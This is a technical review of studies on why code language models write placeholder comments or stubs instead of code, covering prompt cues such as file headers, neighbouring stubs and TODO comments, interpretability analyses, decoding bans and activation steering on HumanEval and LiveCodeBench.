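Copying cannot explain the placeholders on the plain prompt, because a HumanEval prompt contains no stub to copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the neighbour and added only a file header of one or two comment lines above the task. Five headers suggested an exercise, such as "Exercise 4: implement each function below so that the doctests pass." Five suggested finished work, such as a path to a file of reference solutions or an instructor's answer key. Two were neutral, such as `# utils.py`.

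The median deferral rate was 61.8% under the exercise headers, 18.2% under the reference headers and 16.8% under the neutral ones. All 23 models deferred more under exercise headers than under reference headers, and the median of their individual differences was 37.6 points. An exercise header makes a placeholder much more likely, but telling the model that the file contains solutions lowers deferral no further than a neutral file name does.

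Some of the exercise headers contain instructions, such as "fill in the functions", so a model might have been following an instruction rather than picking up on the type of file. Shorter headers with no instruction and almost no difference in wording make this unlikely:

| Header | Compared with | Median rise in deferral | Models with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `# hw3/starter.py` | `# hw3/solution.py` | 16.6 points | 23 of 23 |
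| `# hw3/utils.py` | `# project/utils.py` | 16.9 points | 23 of 23 |
| A statement that the functions are not yet implemented | A statement that they are fully implemented | 22.0 points | 21 of 23 |

In the `utils.py` pair, the file name is neutral and only the folder differs. "hw3" presumably works because homework folders in the training data often contain unfinished functions. The sentence about unimplemented functions is a less clean test because some models repeated it as their first line. When Zhang and colleagues removed these repetitions, the effect reversed for CodeLlama-7B-Python and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

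The format of the docstring matters too, though less. In 76 of the HumanEval prompts, the examples imitate a Python session, with `>>>` before each call. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote these examples as ordinary sentences with the same information, deferral rose on 15 of the 23 models and fell on four. For Coder-1.5B, it rose by 11.8 points.

The researchers wrote all of these headers and neighbours by hand, so the results may depend on their particular choices. A repeat on MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, makes this less of a worry. Exercise headers raised deferral in all 25 models they could compare there, by a median of 30.8 points.

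### Are the deferred tasks too hard?

A simpler explanation is that models write placeholders when they cannot solve the problem, as students do. If so, a benchmark can score a placeholder as a failure without underestimating the model's ability.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Coder-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (Coder-7B) and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. For each task, they measured both competence and the tendency to defer. They measured competence by putting a finished function above the task, which nearly eliminates placeholders, and estimating pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten attempts). They measured the tendency to defer as the log-odds that the response to the plain prompt would open with a placeholder. They then calculated how much of the variation in this tendency between tasks each possible cause could explain.

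Competence explained 8 to 15% of the variation, depending on the model. Four surface features of the prompt explained 33 to 47%: the length of the docstring, the number of `>>>` examples, the number of function definitions, and whether the prompt contains an import. Using four features instead of one accounts for little of this gap, since four random features would explain only about 2.5% with 164 tasks. A more serious complication is that the surface features may overlap with difficulty, since a problem with a long docstring may also be harder. The percentages therefore show which measurements predict placeholders better, but they don't show how much each one causes them.

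The number of deferred tasks that the models could solve gives the difficulty explanation more support than these percentages suggest. With a finished function above the task, each model solved only a minority of its deferred tasks at least half the time:

| Model | Deferred tasks | Solved at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B | 59 | 10 (17%) |
| Coder-7B | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 47 | 9 (19%) |

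The model would therefore probably have failed 100 of the 125 deferred tasks anyway. The deferred tasks also appear to be harder than average. Coder-1.5B solves about 43% of all HumanEval problems on the plain prompt, compared with 17% here, although the two figures come from different kinds of test.

Difficulty still cannot explain the header results, because changing `solution.py` to `starter.py` does not make a problem harder. Qwen3-14B is the clearest example. It solves 72.6% of HumanEval on the plain prompt, yet it deferred on 61.8% of the tasks under exercise headers and on 2.0% under reference headers. Since 72.6% and 61.8% add up to 134.4%, Qwen3-14B must have written placeholders for at least 34% of the tasks even though it could solve them.

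Placeholder rates also differ between models with similar scores. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma4-4B scored 33.5% and 34.1% on HumanEval, but Llama opened 3.7% of its answers with a placeholder comment and Gemma 38.4%. Models do seem to write more placeholders on hard problems, but the rate depends far more on the model and the text around the task than on difficulty.

### The same cue in real files

A homework header above a HumanEval problem is artificial, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at ordinary code. They used a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub, which contained 23,617 functions with docstrings.

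None of those functions began with a placeholder comment. Coder-1.5B writes such comments on 34.8% of HumanEval tasks, so it cannot simply be reproducing their frequency in public code. However, 3.1% of the functions were stubs, written as `pass` or `raise NotImplementedError`. These stubs were clustered, as a function was a stub 12.6% of the time if its file contained another stub and 0.4% of the time otherwise. It is therefore sensible for a model to predict another stub after the first one in a file.

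The researchers then gave each model the text of a real file up to the end of a docstring and let it continue. Half of the 2,860 test functions had a stub a short way above them.

| | Stub above | No stub above |
|---|---|---|
| Functions on which the median model deferred or left the body empty | 34.5% | 1.1% |
| Finished functions on which it did so wrongly | 7.1% | 0.5% |

Among functions with a stub earlier in the file, 34.3% really were stubs, almost exactly the rate at which the median model deferred. About 81% of the deferrals repeated the first line of the nearest stub. When the only other stubs were further down the file, where the model could not see them, wrong deferrals stayed at 0.9%. This rules out the explanation that files with stubs are just harder to complete.

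A model can match the overall rate of placeholders and still leave them in the wrong functions. Roughly 940 of the 1,430 functions below a stub had a real body, and at a rate of 7.1% a typical model would wrongly leave a placeholder in about 67 of them. Every placeholder is a mistake on a benchmark or when someone has asked an editor to complete a function, even if the original programmer left one there too.

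Some of the close match may come from memorization. Many of the files were probably in the models' training data, and 40.6% of the first lines the models wrote were identical to the real ones. Repeating the test with files written after the models were trained would show how much memorization contributed.

The test also doesn't explain why models often write `# Your code here` by default, since that comment never opened a function in the sample. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sample excludes near-duplicate files, and course templates are often near-duplicates. A tool such as nbgrader inserts the same comment into every assignment that uses its default settings, so the training data could contain many copies that are missing from the sample. Most developers do not publish their training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

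### Editors and chat prompts

An editor usually has text on both sides of the cursor. Some models can use both through fill-in-the-middle, a mode in which the prompt contains the code before and after a gap and the model fills the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested four models in this mode, again looking only at the first line.

With a stub below the gap and no extra function above it, Coder-1.5B deferred on 27.4 to 49.4% of the tasks, depending on the function, and Coder-7B on 62.8 to 67.1%. The middle-sized Qwen2.5-Coder-3B deferred on at least 97.6%. A stub above the gap also raised deferral in all four models, to between 74.4 and 98.6%.

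Coder-1.5B deferred on 1.2% of the tasks when the gap had no extra code on either side, compared with 36.0% for the same prompts in ordinary completion. The fill-in-the-middle markup alone seems to remove most of this model's default placeholders, though it is unclear why.

Using a chat template removes the problem more completely. Zhang and colleagues gave the tasks to three instruct models this way and let them answer freely. None of the models wrote a placeholder instead of code on any task, even when a stub appeared above the code they had to write. In more than 90% of the answers, the models also filled in that stub.

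The result changed when the researchers began the model's own answer with the code prompt and had the model continue from there. After a stub, the instruct version of Coder-1.5B deferred on 37.0% of the tasks, the 7B version on 31.9% and Qwen3-8B on 4.3%. Without a stub, the rates were 0.6% or lower. A chat template therefore protects a model from stubs mainly when the model writes its whole answer itself. Placeholders of this kind are largely a problem for base models, code editors and harnesses that use completion prompts.

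### Inside the network

Zhang and colleagues also examined how the surrounding text affects the model's calculations. At each position in the text, the model has an internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer in a stack updates in turn. The final state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Parts of each layer called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so a header or a stub can influence what comes next.

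To find the layer at which a placeholder becomes more likely than code, the researchers used a logit lens, which converts a middle layer's state into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They applied it to tasks on which the model ended up writing a placeholder. At layer 18 of Coder-1.5B, tokens that begin code had 54% of the probability, and tokens that open a comment had 3%. The two were equal at layer 20, and comment tokens then peaked at 77%. In Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and the instruct version of Qwen3-8B, the comment tokens also rose only in the last third of the layers. The lens covers only the next token, so these results do not mean that the middle layers contained a finished solution.

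The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal state at the start of a statement and predicts whether a comment or code will follow. Given one state of each kind from the late layers, the probe correctly identified which was which about 99% of the time. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they also changed the states using a method called steering. They calculated the average difference between comment states and code states and added it to the state where the model was about to write code.

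In Coder-7B, this steering changed the outcome on 68 of the 131 tasks that had opened with code, while random changes of the same size affected only 4, which is strong evidence that the difference influences what the model writes. The result for Coder-1.5B is much weaker, at 26 of 98 tasks against 20 for random changes. In Qwen3-8B's instruct version, steering mostly produced comments that explained the code (29, against only 4 placeholders). The researchers therefore located a choice between comment and code, and the choice of a placeholder over a useful comment may depend on something else.

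Two further techniques show how the header and the neighbour affect this late choice. In one, activation patching, the researchers ran the model on a prompt that favoured a solution and on one that favoured a placeholder. They then copied one layer's output from the solution run into the placeholder run. If the prediction shifts towards code, that layer's output already carries the influence of the header or neighbour. In Coder-1.5B, patching produced half of the header's effect by layer 15 and half of the neighbour's by layer 19. The header also reached the halfway point first in the other two models, but only by one layer.

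An attention knock-out instead stops the model from attending to a chosen piece of text in some of its layers. The figures below are the share of each effect that disappeared.

| Text that the model could not attend to | Layers | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| File header | First half | 77 to 87% in all three models |
| Body of the neighbour | Second half | 83 to 92% in the two Qwen models, 55% in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |

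A plausible interpretation is that the header affects how the network represents everything after it, starting in the early layers, whereas the network retrieves the neighbour's stub only when it writes the next line. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because the researchers blocked attention to the header from all later positions, but to the neighbour only from the point where the model writes its answer. They describe the split into halves as exploratory.

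Steering gives separate evidence for two routes. Pushing the models' internal states in a "placeholder" direction had a larger effect than the header, but reproduced at most 23% of the neighbour's effect in any of the three models.

The copying involves a small group of attention heads. Zhang and colleagues picked the 16 heads that attended most to the neighbour's body (2 to 4% of all heads). Knocking these out removed 28 to 58% of the neighbour's effect, while knocking out random groups of 16 removed at most 4%. Part of the signal then passes through three other heads that make a comment more likely.

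Most of the important heads were not induction heads, the best-known copying mechanism in language models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. They accounted for only 7 to 13% of the effect that the researchers could assign to individual heads. The copying is spread over many parts of the network, so there is no single component to switch off. The detailed analysis covers only three models, none larger than 7 billion parameters.

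### TODO comments and other flaws in the prompt

Programmers often leave comments that begin with "TODO" to mark work they have put off. In *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2024) studied how these comments affect a model's output. They collected 380 of them from Python projects on GitHub, deleted the body of the function containing each one, and had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, write a new body from three different prompts. Two people then judged whether the new code still had the problem the comment described.

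| Prompt | Functions without the problem |
|---|---|
| Signature and docstring | 82 of 380 |
| The same, with the TODO comment added to the docstring | 66 of 380 |
| The same, with the comment added but the word "TODO" deleted | 99 of 380 |

In one case, Copilot wrote a parallel executor when the prompt contained "parallel executor" but not when it contained "TODO: parallel executor". OBrien and colleagues suggest that in the training data, code near a TODO comment usually lacks the feature it mentions, whereas code near a plain description usually has it. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for headers, where a single word also made a difference.

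Adding the full TODO comment brought the problem back in 29 of the 82 functions that had been free of it, or 35%. The paper's summary mistakenly applies this percentage to all 380 comments. The comment helped in 13 other functions, so the net loss was 16 functions. A split as uneven as 29 to 13 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but the average harm is modest. The judges knew that the prompts differed, and nobody ran the code.

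*Analyzing the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on the Code Completion Performance* (Witte, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, found that comments such as "TODO" or "FIXME" had almost no effect on three small models' scores at completing Java methods. The models completed methods in files that contained such comments, with the comments left in or taken out. Taking them out lowered the scores slightly, if anything. The scores mostly measured how closely the output resembled the original text, which is a poor guide to whether code works.

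The position of the comments probably explains much of the difference. Witte examined 40 of the files by hand and found the comment directly above the target method in only six, and two of those comments described something the method could have fixed. OBrien and colleagues put every comment inside the docstring of the function Copilot had to write. The word "TODO" somewhere in a file does not seem to do much harm, and certainly far less than a neighbouring function with no code in it.

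Assistants also pick up faulty code from comments. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, took 1,000 Python files with a known defect, cut out the faulty lines, and put them back nearby as a comment. They asked Copilot and Cursor, another coding assistant, to fill the gap. Even without the comment, the defect reappeared in 394 to 589 of the files, depending on the assistant and its model. The comment raised these numbers by 21 to 25% on average and 58% at most, from 416 files to 658.

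The defects still increased when Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each comment, so the assistants were not always copying exactly. Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code reduced the defects by at most 22%. However, the comment contained the lines that had originally filled the gap, so it was an unusually strong hint about what belonged there.

Copilot was much more sensitive to comments below the gap than above it, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because it uses fill-in-the-middle. Zhang and colleagues' tests do not suggest that fill-in-the-middle generally makes models more sensitive to what is below the gap. A stub there had less effect than one above the gap on Coder-1.5B and Coder-7B, and only slightly more on the 3B model.

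The largest drop came from flaws in the code itself. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models partly written solutions to HumanEval problems. When the researchers introduced a potential bug into the written part, pass@1 fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. This task was harder than one with a stub or a header because the models could only add code after the bug, so a correct program had to work around it. A model that sees `pass` in the function above can still write a normal solution below.

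## What placeholders cost on HumanEval

A placeholder lowers a model's HumanEval score only if the model would otherwise have passed the task. Models write many of their placeholders on tasks they would have failed anyway, so the score can drop by much less than the share of tasks with placeholders.

*StarCoder* (2023), which introduced an open code model of the same name, describes HumanEval answers that contained only `pass` or a comment such as "Insert code here". Its researchers saw this failure in every model they evaluated. To prevent it, they put the file name `solutions/solution_1.py` and a comment announcing a correct implementation above each task. This raised StarCoder's score from 33.6% to 40.8% but had a negligible effect on StarCoderBase, a closely related model. The added text may also have improved the code itself, so the increase does not measure how much the placeholders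 had lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring that by leaving the prompt unchanged and blocking placeholders as the model wrote.

### Placeholder rates and scores

Zhang and colleagues report that, under the plain prompt, 11 of 21 comparable models opened at least 10% of function bodies with a placeholder comment, though their results table lists 12 such models. The median rate was 11.6%. These figures exclude stubs, so they are slightly lower than the deferral rates in the previous section.

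The table lists ten of the models. "Ban" means the researchers blocked placeholder comments during generation. The last column gives the p-value of the change, explained below.

| Model | Placeholder rate | pass@1 | Change with ban (points) | Rescues / breaks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrammarCoder-1.5B | 79.9% | 5.5% | +21.3 | 35 / 0 | <0.001 |
| Gemma4-4B | 38.4% | 34.1% | +1.8 | 7 / 4 | 0.55 |
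| Coder-1.5B | 34.8% | 42.7% | +7.3 | 14 / 2 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 29.9% | 28.7% | −0.6 | 2 / 3 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24.4% | 29.3% | +1.8 | 3 / 0 | 0.25 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 23.2% | 32.9% | +2.4 | 5 / 1 | 0.22 |
| Coder-1.5B, instruct version | 14.0% | 59.1% | +5.5 | 9 / 0 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 72.0% | +1.8 | 4 / 1 | 0.38 |
| Coder-7B | 9.1% | 61.0% | +1.8 | 4 / 1 | 0.38 |
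| Seed-Coder-8B | 0.0% | 81.1% | 0.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 |

### How the ban works

Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A ban sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Z} \quad \text{for every allowed token } s,$$

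where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a model gives `#` a probability of 0.6, `binary` 0.3 and `return` 0.1 (invented numbers). Blocking `#` leaves Z = 0.4, so `binary` rises to 0.75 and `return` to 0.25. A model that always takes the most likely token now writes `binary` instead of starting a comment.

Blocking `#` would also prevent useful comments, so Zhang and colleagues blocked only placeholder comments. When their software detected one, it went back to where the comment began and blocked it there.

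The models always chose the most likely token, so the ban should not change an answer that contains no placeholder comment. Any task that went from failing to passing under the ban, or from passing to failing, should therefore be one where the model had originally written a placeholder comment.

### Testing 14 rescues against 2 breaks

Coder-1.5B solved 70 of the 164 problems (42.7%) without the ban and 82 (50.0%) with it, a rise of 7.3 points. With the ban, it solved 14 problems it had failed without it and failed 2 it had solved. The ban can cause such failures because a model can write `# Your code here` and still follow it with a correct program.

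To check whether such a result could be chance, Zhang and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which compares two sets of pass-or-fail results on the same tasks. The test ignores the 148 tasks with the same result both times. If the ban made no real difference, each of the other 16 would be as likely to be a rescue as a break, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction:

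$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{16}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{2\,(1 + 16 + 120)}{65{,}536} \approx 0.004$$

The three terms in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two breaks among 16 tasks, and the factor of 2 covers the equally uneven splits with 14, 15 or 16 breaks. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 times in 1,000. A rerun of the same model should give the same answers, so the p-value concerns whether the effect would hold on other problems of this kind.

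The exact test has little power to detect small effects. Five rescues and no breaks would raise a score by 3.0 points, yet p would be 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a less cautious version called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from p. This lowers p to about 0.002 for Coder-1.5B but would not make any other model's result significant.

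Testing 21 models risks false positives, since about one in 20 tests can come out significant by chance at the 0.05 threshold. The p-values in the table are not corrected for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0024, and only GrammarCoder's result meets it. Coder-1.5B's result is still fairly credible because its instruct version shows the same pattern, although the two models are too closely related to count as independent evidence.

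### Did the placeholders cause the failures?

Banning comments interferes with generation, and any interference might improve some answers by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a matched control that blocked random tokens, and Coder-1.5B's score stayed the same. When they put two finished functions above each task, the model wrote no placeholder comments, and banning comments changed its score by only 0.6 points. Both results suggest that the gain comes from removing placeholders.

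The placeholder comment doesn't affect how the program runs, because Python ignores comments. The researchers confirmed that deleting TODO comments from the finished answers left the score unchanged. The failures must come from what the model writes after the comment. Sometimes this is only `pass`, as on problem 79, but 65 of Coder-1.5B's 95 failed answers in one experiment had a comment followed by wrong code. Better extraction recovered GPT-4's programs in 2023, but it can't recover these tasks because the replies contain no correct program, so the model has to write the answer again without the placeholder.

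### Frequency does not predict cost

Gemma4-4B opened 38.4% of its function bodies with a placeholder comment, more than Coder-1.5B, but the ban raised its score by only 1.8 points. The ban rescued 7 tasks and broke 4, so the gain could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B opened 29.9% of its function bodies this way and lost one task overall under the ban. The instruct version of Coder-1.5B wrote placeholder comments less than half as often, yet gained nine tasks.

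The ban rescued 39% of placeholder tasks for the instruct version of Coder-1.5B, 25% for the base version, 11% for Gemma4-4B and 4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B. A low share can mean that the model could not solve the tasks, or that it had already solved them despite the placeholder. Gemma4-4B's four breaks suggest that it had already solved some of its tasks.

GrammarCoder had the highest placeholder rate and the largest gain, but its score is hard to interpret. The ban raised its score from 5.5% to 26.8%, whereas Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 63.4% for the same model in *Grammar-Based Code Representation*. They trained it to write a program partly as a series of grammar rules, such as "a module contains a function definition", and to rebuild the code from those rules. A harness that treats it as an ordinary text model might well lower its score, though Zhang and colleagues do not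 explain the difference. Even with the ban, GrammarCoder solved about 60 fewer problems than in its developers' evaluation, so placeholder comments explain only part of the gap.

Only GrammarCoder and the two versions of Coder-1.5B gained significantly. Zhang and colleagues also combined all 21 models in one statistical analysis, which allowed for differences in ability between models and in difficulty between tasks:

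| Models included | Estimated effect of the ban | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | +0.22 | 0.00003 |
| Without both versions of Coder-1.5B | not reported | 0.001 |
| Without GrammarCoder either | +0.08 | 0.17 |

The effect is a coefficient of the statistical model, not a number of percentage points. The researchers had not planned the last analysis in advance, but it shows how much the overall result depends on three models.

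Placeholders probably lowered the other 18 models' scores slightly. Together, these models had 44 rescues and 20 breaks, a net gain of 24 tasks out of 2,952, or 0.8 points. That split would be very unlikely if rescues and breaks were equally probable and the tasks were independent. The tasks aren't fully independent, since every model had the same 164 problems and several models are related. But the combined analysis also had no term for the pairing of each model's two answers to a task, which makes it less sensitive.

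### Why banning all comments can backfire

A simpler remedy is to block every comment. For Coder-1.5B, this worked slightly better than blocking only placeholders. It rescued 18 tasks and broke 4, raising the score by 8.5 points. Most of the gain came from the 57 tasks where the model had opened with a placeholder comment. When Zhang and colleagues blocked only comments that weren't placeholders, the score rose by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

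Banning all comments hurt other models. It broke seven tasks for Seed-Coder-8B, which opened no answers with a placeholder comment and so had little to gain, and six for the instruct version of Coder-7B. Banning only placeholder comments broke no tasks for either model. For the instruct version of Qwen3-8B, the full ban fixed 13 tasks but broke 13 others whose comments contained valid reasoning.

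Nguyen and colleagues prove that a ban cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if that answer is still allowed, because the scaling step divides by a number no greater than one. A ban on placeholders comes close to meeting this condition, since a correct program doesn't need `# Your code here`. A ban on all comments also removes reasoning that can lead to the answer, so it can help or hurt. The proof assumes that the model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, so it doesn't cover Zhang and colleagues' models, which always took the most likely token. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) adds that small models may need to write down intermediate steps, which makes restrictions on their output riskier.

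Comments can serve as such steps because a model uses its own earlier text as input, so a comment that names the right algorithm can guide the code below it. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. They took the opening comments from three stronger models' solutions and placed them at the start of four weaker models' answers.

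| Comment at the start of the answer | Average change in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| From a correct solution to the problem | +17.2 points |
| The same lines in random order | +11.7 points |
| From a solution to a different problem | −20.8 points |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 points |

When Pan and colleagues changed one key step in the correct comments and kept the rest, the scores fell back to about where they had been without comments. The benefit therefore depends on the solution the comment describes. The large losses from unrelated comments also show that the models follow a comment even when it doesn't fit the problem.

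Stronger models helped the weaker ones in this experiment, so the gains do not measure the value of a model's own comments. Pan and colleagues tested that separately by telling 14 models to write no comments. Scores fell the most for three models that usually began with a block of comments: Gemma-4-E4B (14.5 points), GPT-5.4-Nano (13.6) and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (6.9). Most of the other models' scores changed little.

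Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on HumanEval when they wrote the first line of the function body themselves and let the model continue. All changes are in percentage points.

| First line of the function body | Coder-1.5B | Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An empty `#` | −15.9 | −18.3 |
| A comment with a generic plan | −26.2 | −32.3 |
| A comment describing the correct algorithm in one sentence | +9.1 | +6.7 |
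| The first line of a correct solution, as code | +25.6 | +14.0 |
| The same line in a comment labelled "Verified approach" | −12.8 | −23.2 |

The gains are unsurprising, since the one-sentence description and the line of code both give away part of the answer. The comment in the last row also contains a correct line of code, but it lowers the score. Coder-1.5B followed this comment with only more comments in 81 of the 164 tasks. Without the label, the same commented line lowered the score by only 3.7 points, which was not significant. Even a correct comment can therefore do harm by keeping the model writing comments.

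### Editing the model's internal state

Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent placeholders without blocking any tokens. In their steering experiments, adding a certain direction to the internal state could make a model write a comment, so subtracting it should make code more likely. At the start of each statement, a linear probe estimates the probability that a comment will follow. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the software subtracts the direction:

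$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha d$$

Here h is the internal state, d is the direction and α is the strength of the change. The model can still write a comment if its tendency to do so is strong enough. Another version, called whitespace-gated, uses whitespace in the text instead of the probe to determine when to make the edit.

The table compares both versions with the ban on all comments. The changes are in percentage points on HumanEval.

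| Model | pass@1 | Edit, probe-gated | Edit, whitespace-gated | Ban on all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B, instruct version | 45.7% | +17.7 | +19.5 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct version | 68.3% | +4.3 | +5.5 | 0.0 |
| Coder-1.5B | 42.1% | +5.5 | +6.1 | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 29.3% | +2.4 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Coder-7B | 59.8% | +1.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.2% | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
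| Seed-Coder-8B | 78.7% | −1.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

Editing clearly outperformed the ban only for the two instruct models. For Qwen3-8B, editing beat the ban by 5.5 points (p = 0.012), partly because the model still passed six tasks that the ban made it fail. However, editing's gain over no intervention was not significant (p = 0.09).

The instruct version of Coder-1.5B has the largest gain in the table, 19.5 points, but its starting score was unusually low. Without either remedy, it scored 45.7% here and 59.1% in the placeholder-ban experiment, a difference larger than the effect of most remedies. It reached 65.2% with the edit, about the same as the 64.6% it reached with the placeholder ban. These results suggest that the edit may have recovered tasks that the model lost because of the test setup. They do not show that the two methods are equally good, because the two experiments used different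 versions of the generation code.

The researchers also chose some settings after trying several, which tends to inflate the best results. On BigCodeBench-hard, a set of harder tasks, neither kind of edit was significantly better than the ban.

Editing was more useful when the prompt itself encouraged placeholders. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such prompts and turn on the edit, which it did for at most 1% of ordinary prompts. They also banned placeholders and stubs at the first token. Adding the edit to this ban raised Coder-7B's score by 10.4 points when the problem followed an exercise header, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's by 7.9 points when it followed a function containing only `...`. The other combinations of model and prompt showed no reliable benefit.

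### Adding a finished function

Placing a finished function above the task in the prompt nearly eliminates placeholders and requires no access to the model's internal state. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with the placeholder ban on 20 models, which together had written placeholders for 505 tasks. The models solved 78 of these tasks with the finished function and 67 with the ban.

But the finished function also broke 246 tasks on which the models had not deferred. It changes the prompt for every task, so a model may write a different program even where it had no trouble before. The placeholder ban caused only 22 breaks across 21 models in the main experiment. The researchers do not report whether the extra function also rescued tasks without a placeholder, so its overall effect on the scores is unclear. The ranking of the models changed little (the rank correlation was 0.87, where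 1 means an identical order). Still, because the models were given a different prompt, the change in their scores is a poor estimate of how much placeholders lower scores.

### Chat prompts, gap-filling and other languages

All the scores from Zhang and colleagues in this section come from completion prompts, even for the instruct models. The instruct models did not defer when they answered freely under a chat template, so the gains above do not apply to the way people normally use them.

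The chat template can raise scores by much more than the placeholder ban. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) reports a HumanEval score of 61.6% for Coder-7B. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports 72.0% for the same base model with its chat template, and close to 61.6% without it. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the two papers report 64.0% and 83.5%. The placeholder ban gained Coder-7B only 1.8 points, so placeholder comments probably explain little of its 10.4-point difference. The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between models. Seed-Coder-8B, which has no chat template, scored 77.4% in its developers' evaluation, 5.4 points above Coder-7B with the template and 15.8 above it without.

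In fill-in-the-middle mode, deferral depended strongly on the surrounding code, including file headers as well as the stubs described in the previous section. The three Qwen2.5-Coder models deferred on 47 to 58% of the tasks under exercise headers and on 5 to 24% under reference headers. A finished function below the gap kept deferral at 0.2% or less. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the first line in these tests and did not run the programs, so the number of tasks that failed because of deferral is unknown.

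They likewise looked only at first lines in Java, C++ and JavaScript, using translated versions of HumanEval. The median placeholder rate across the 21 models was 16.5% in Java, 1.9% in C++ and 0.6% in JavaScript, compared with 11.6% in Python. A model's rate in one language is a poor guide to its rate in another:

| Model | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B | 34.8% | 6.3% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
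| Qwen3-8B, instruct version | 7.9% | 41.1% | 17.4% | 28.6% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 23.2% | 66.5% | 34.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 24.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The rates did not predict how many points these models lost in Python, so they are also weak evidence of the losses in the other languages.

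## Two checks on the cause of a failure

If a model scores higher when it cannot write comments, its own placeholders may have been lowering its score. This explanation held up for Coder-1.5B on HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, banning comments seemed to help far more, adding 20.9 points, but Zhang and colleagues found that the placeholder was already in the prompt, so the model had not introduced it.

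### The line in LiveCodeBench's prompt

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark designed to avoid testing models on problems from their training data. It collects new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so researchers can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. LeetCode problems come with starter code for a function. For the other two sites, the model writes a whole program that reads from standard input (the text a program receives when it runs) and prints the answer.

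The prompt shows the model the expected format in a fenced block. For a LeetCode problem, the block contains the starter code. The 276 standard-input problems, out of 511 in a 2024 version of the benchmark, have no starter code, so their block contains only `# YOUR CODE HERE`. Zhang and colleagues describe the completion prompt as ending with this line, but the instruct-model prompt printed in the 2024 paper has a short label for the answer after it.

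They checked how often four models repeated the line on 67 problems. They then deleted the line from the prompt and tested the ban again on three of the models.

| Model | Completions that repeated the line | Effect of the ban once the line was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B | 67 of 67 | None (35.8% with and without it) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 67 of 67 | None (0% with and without it) |
| Coder-7B | 9 of 67 | +3.0 points (2 rescues, no breaks, p = 0.50) |
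| Seed-Coder-8B | 7 of 67 | Not reported |

The 20.9 points correspond to 14 of the 67 problems. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model that gained them, but only Coder-1.5B fits, because the two larger models copied the line fewer than 14 times and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved nothing even without it. None of the gain remained after the line was deleted. At least part of it should have remained if it had come from the model's own habit of writing placeholders, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to copying and do not count LiveCodeBench as evidence about the ban.

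Seed-Coder-8B's results support the same conclusion. The model never opened an answer with a placeholder comment on the plain HumanEval prompt, but it repeated LiveCodeBench's placeholder line seven times.

The ban did repair real format failures under the original prompt, but deleting one line would have prevented them. The test also cannot rule out a small effect of the model's own placeholders. Coder-1.5B gained 7.3 points on HumanEval, and a gain of that size would be about five problems out of 67, which random variation could mask.

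The line is still in use. EvalScope, a current harness, includes it in the prompt shown in its *Live-Code-Bench* documentation. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) reproduces the prompt of another harness, lighteval, which also contains the line. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends the benchmark to more programming languages, includes it too. Since *Multi-LCB* converts every problem to standard input, the line may now appear in prompts for problems that used to have starter code.

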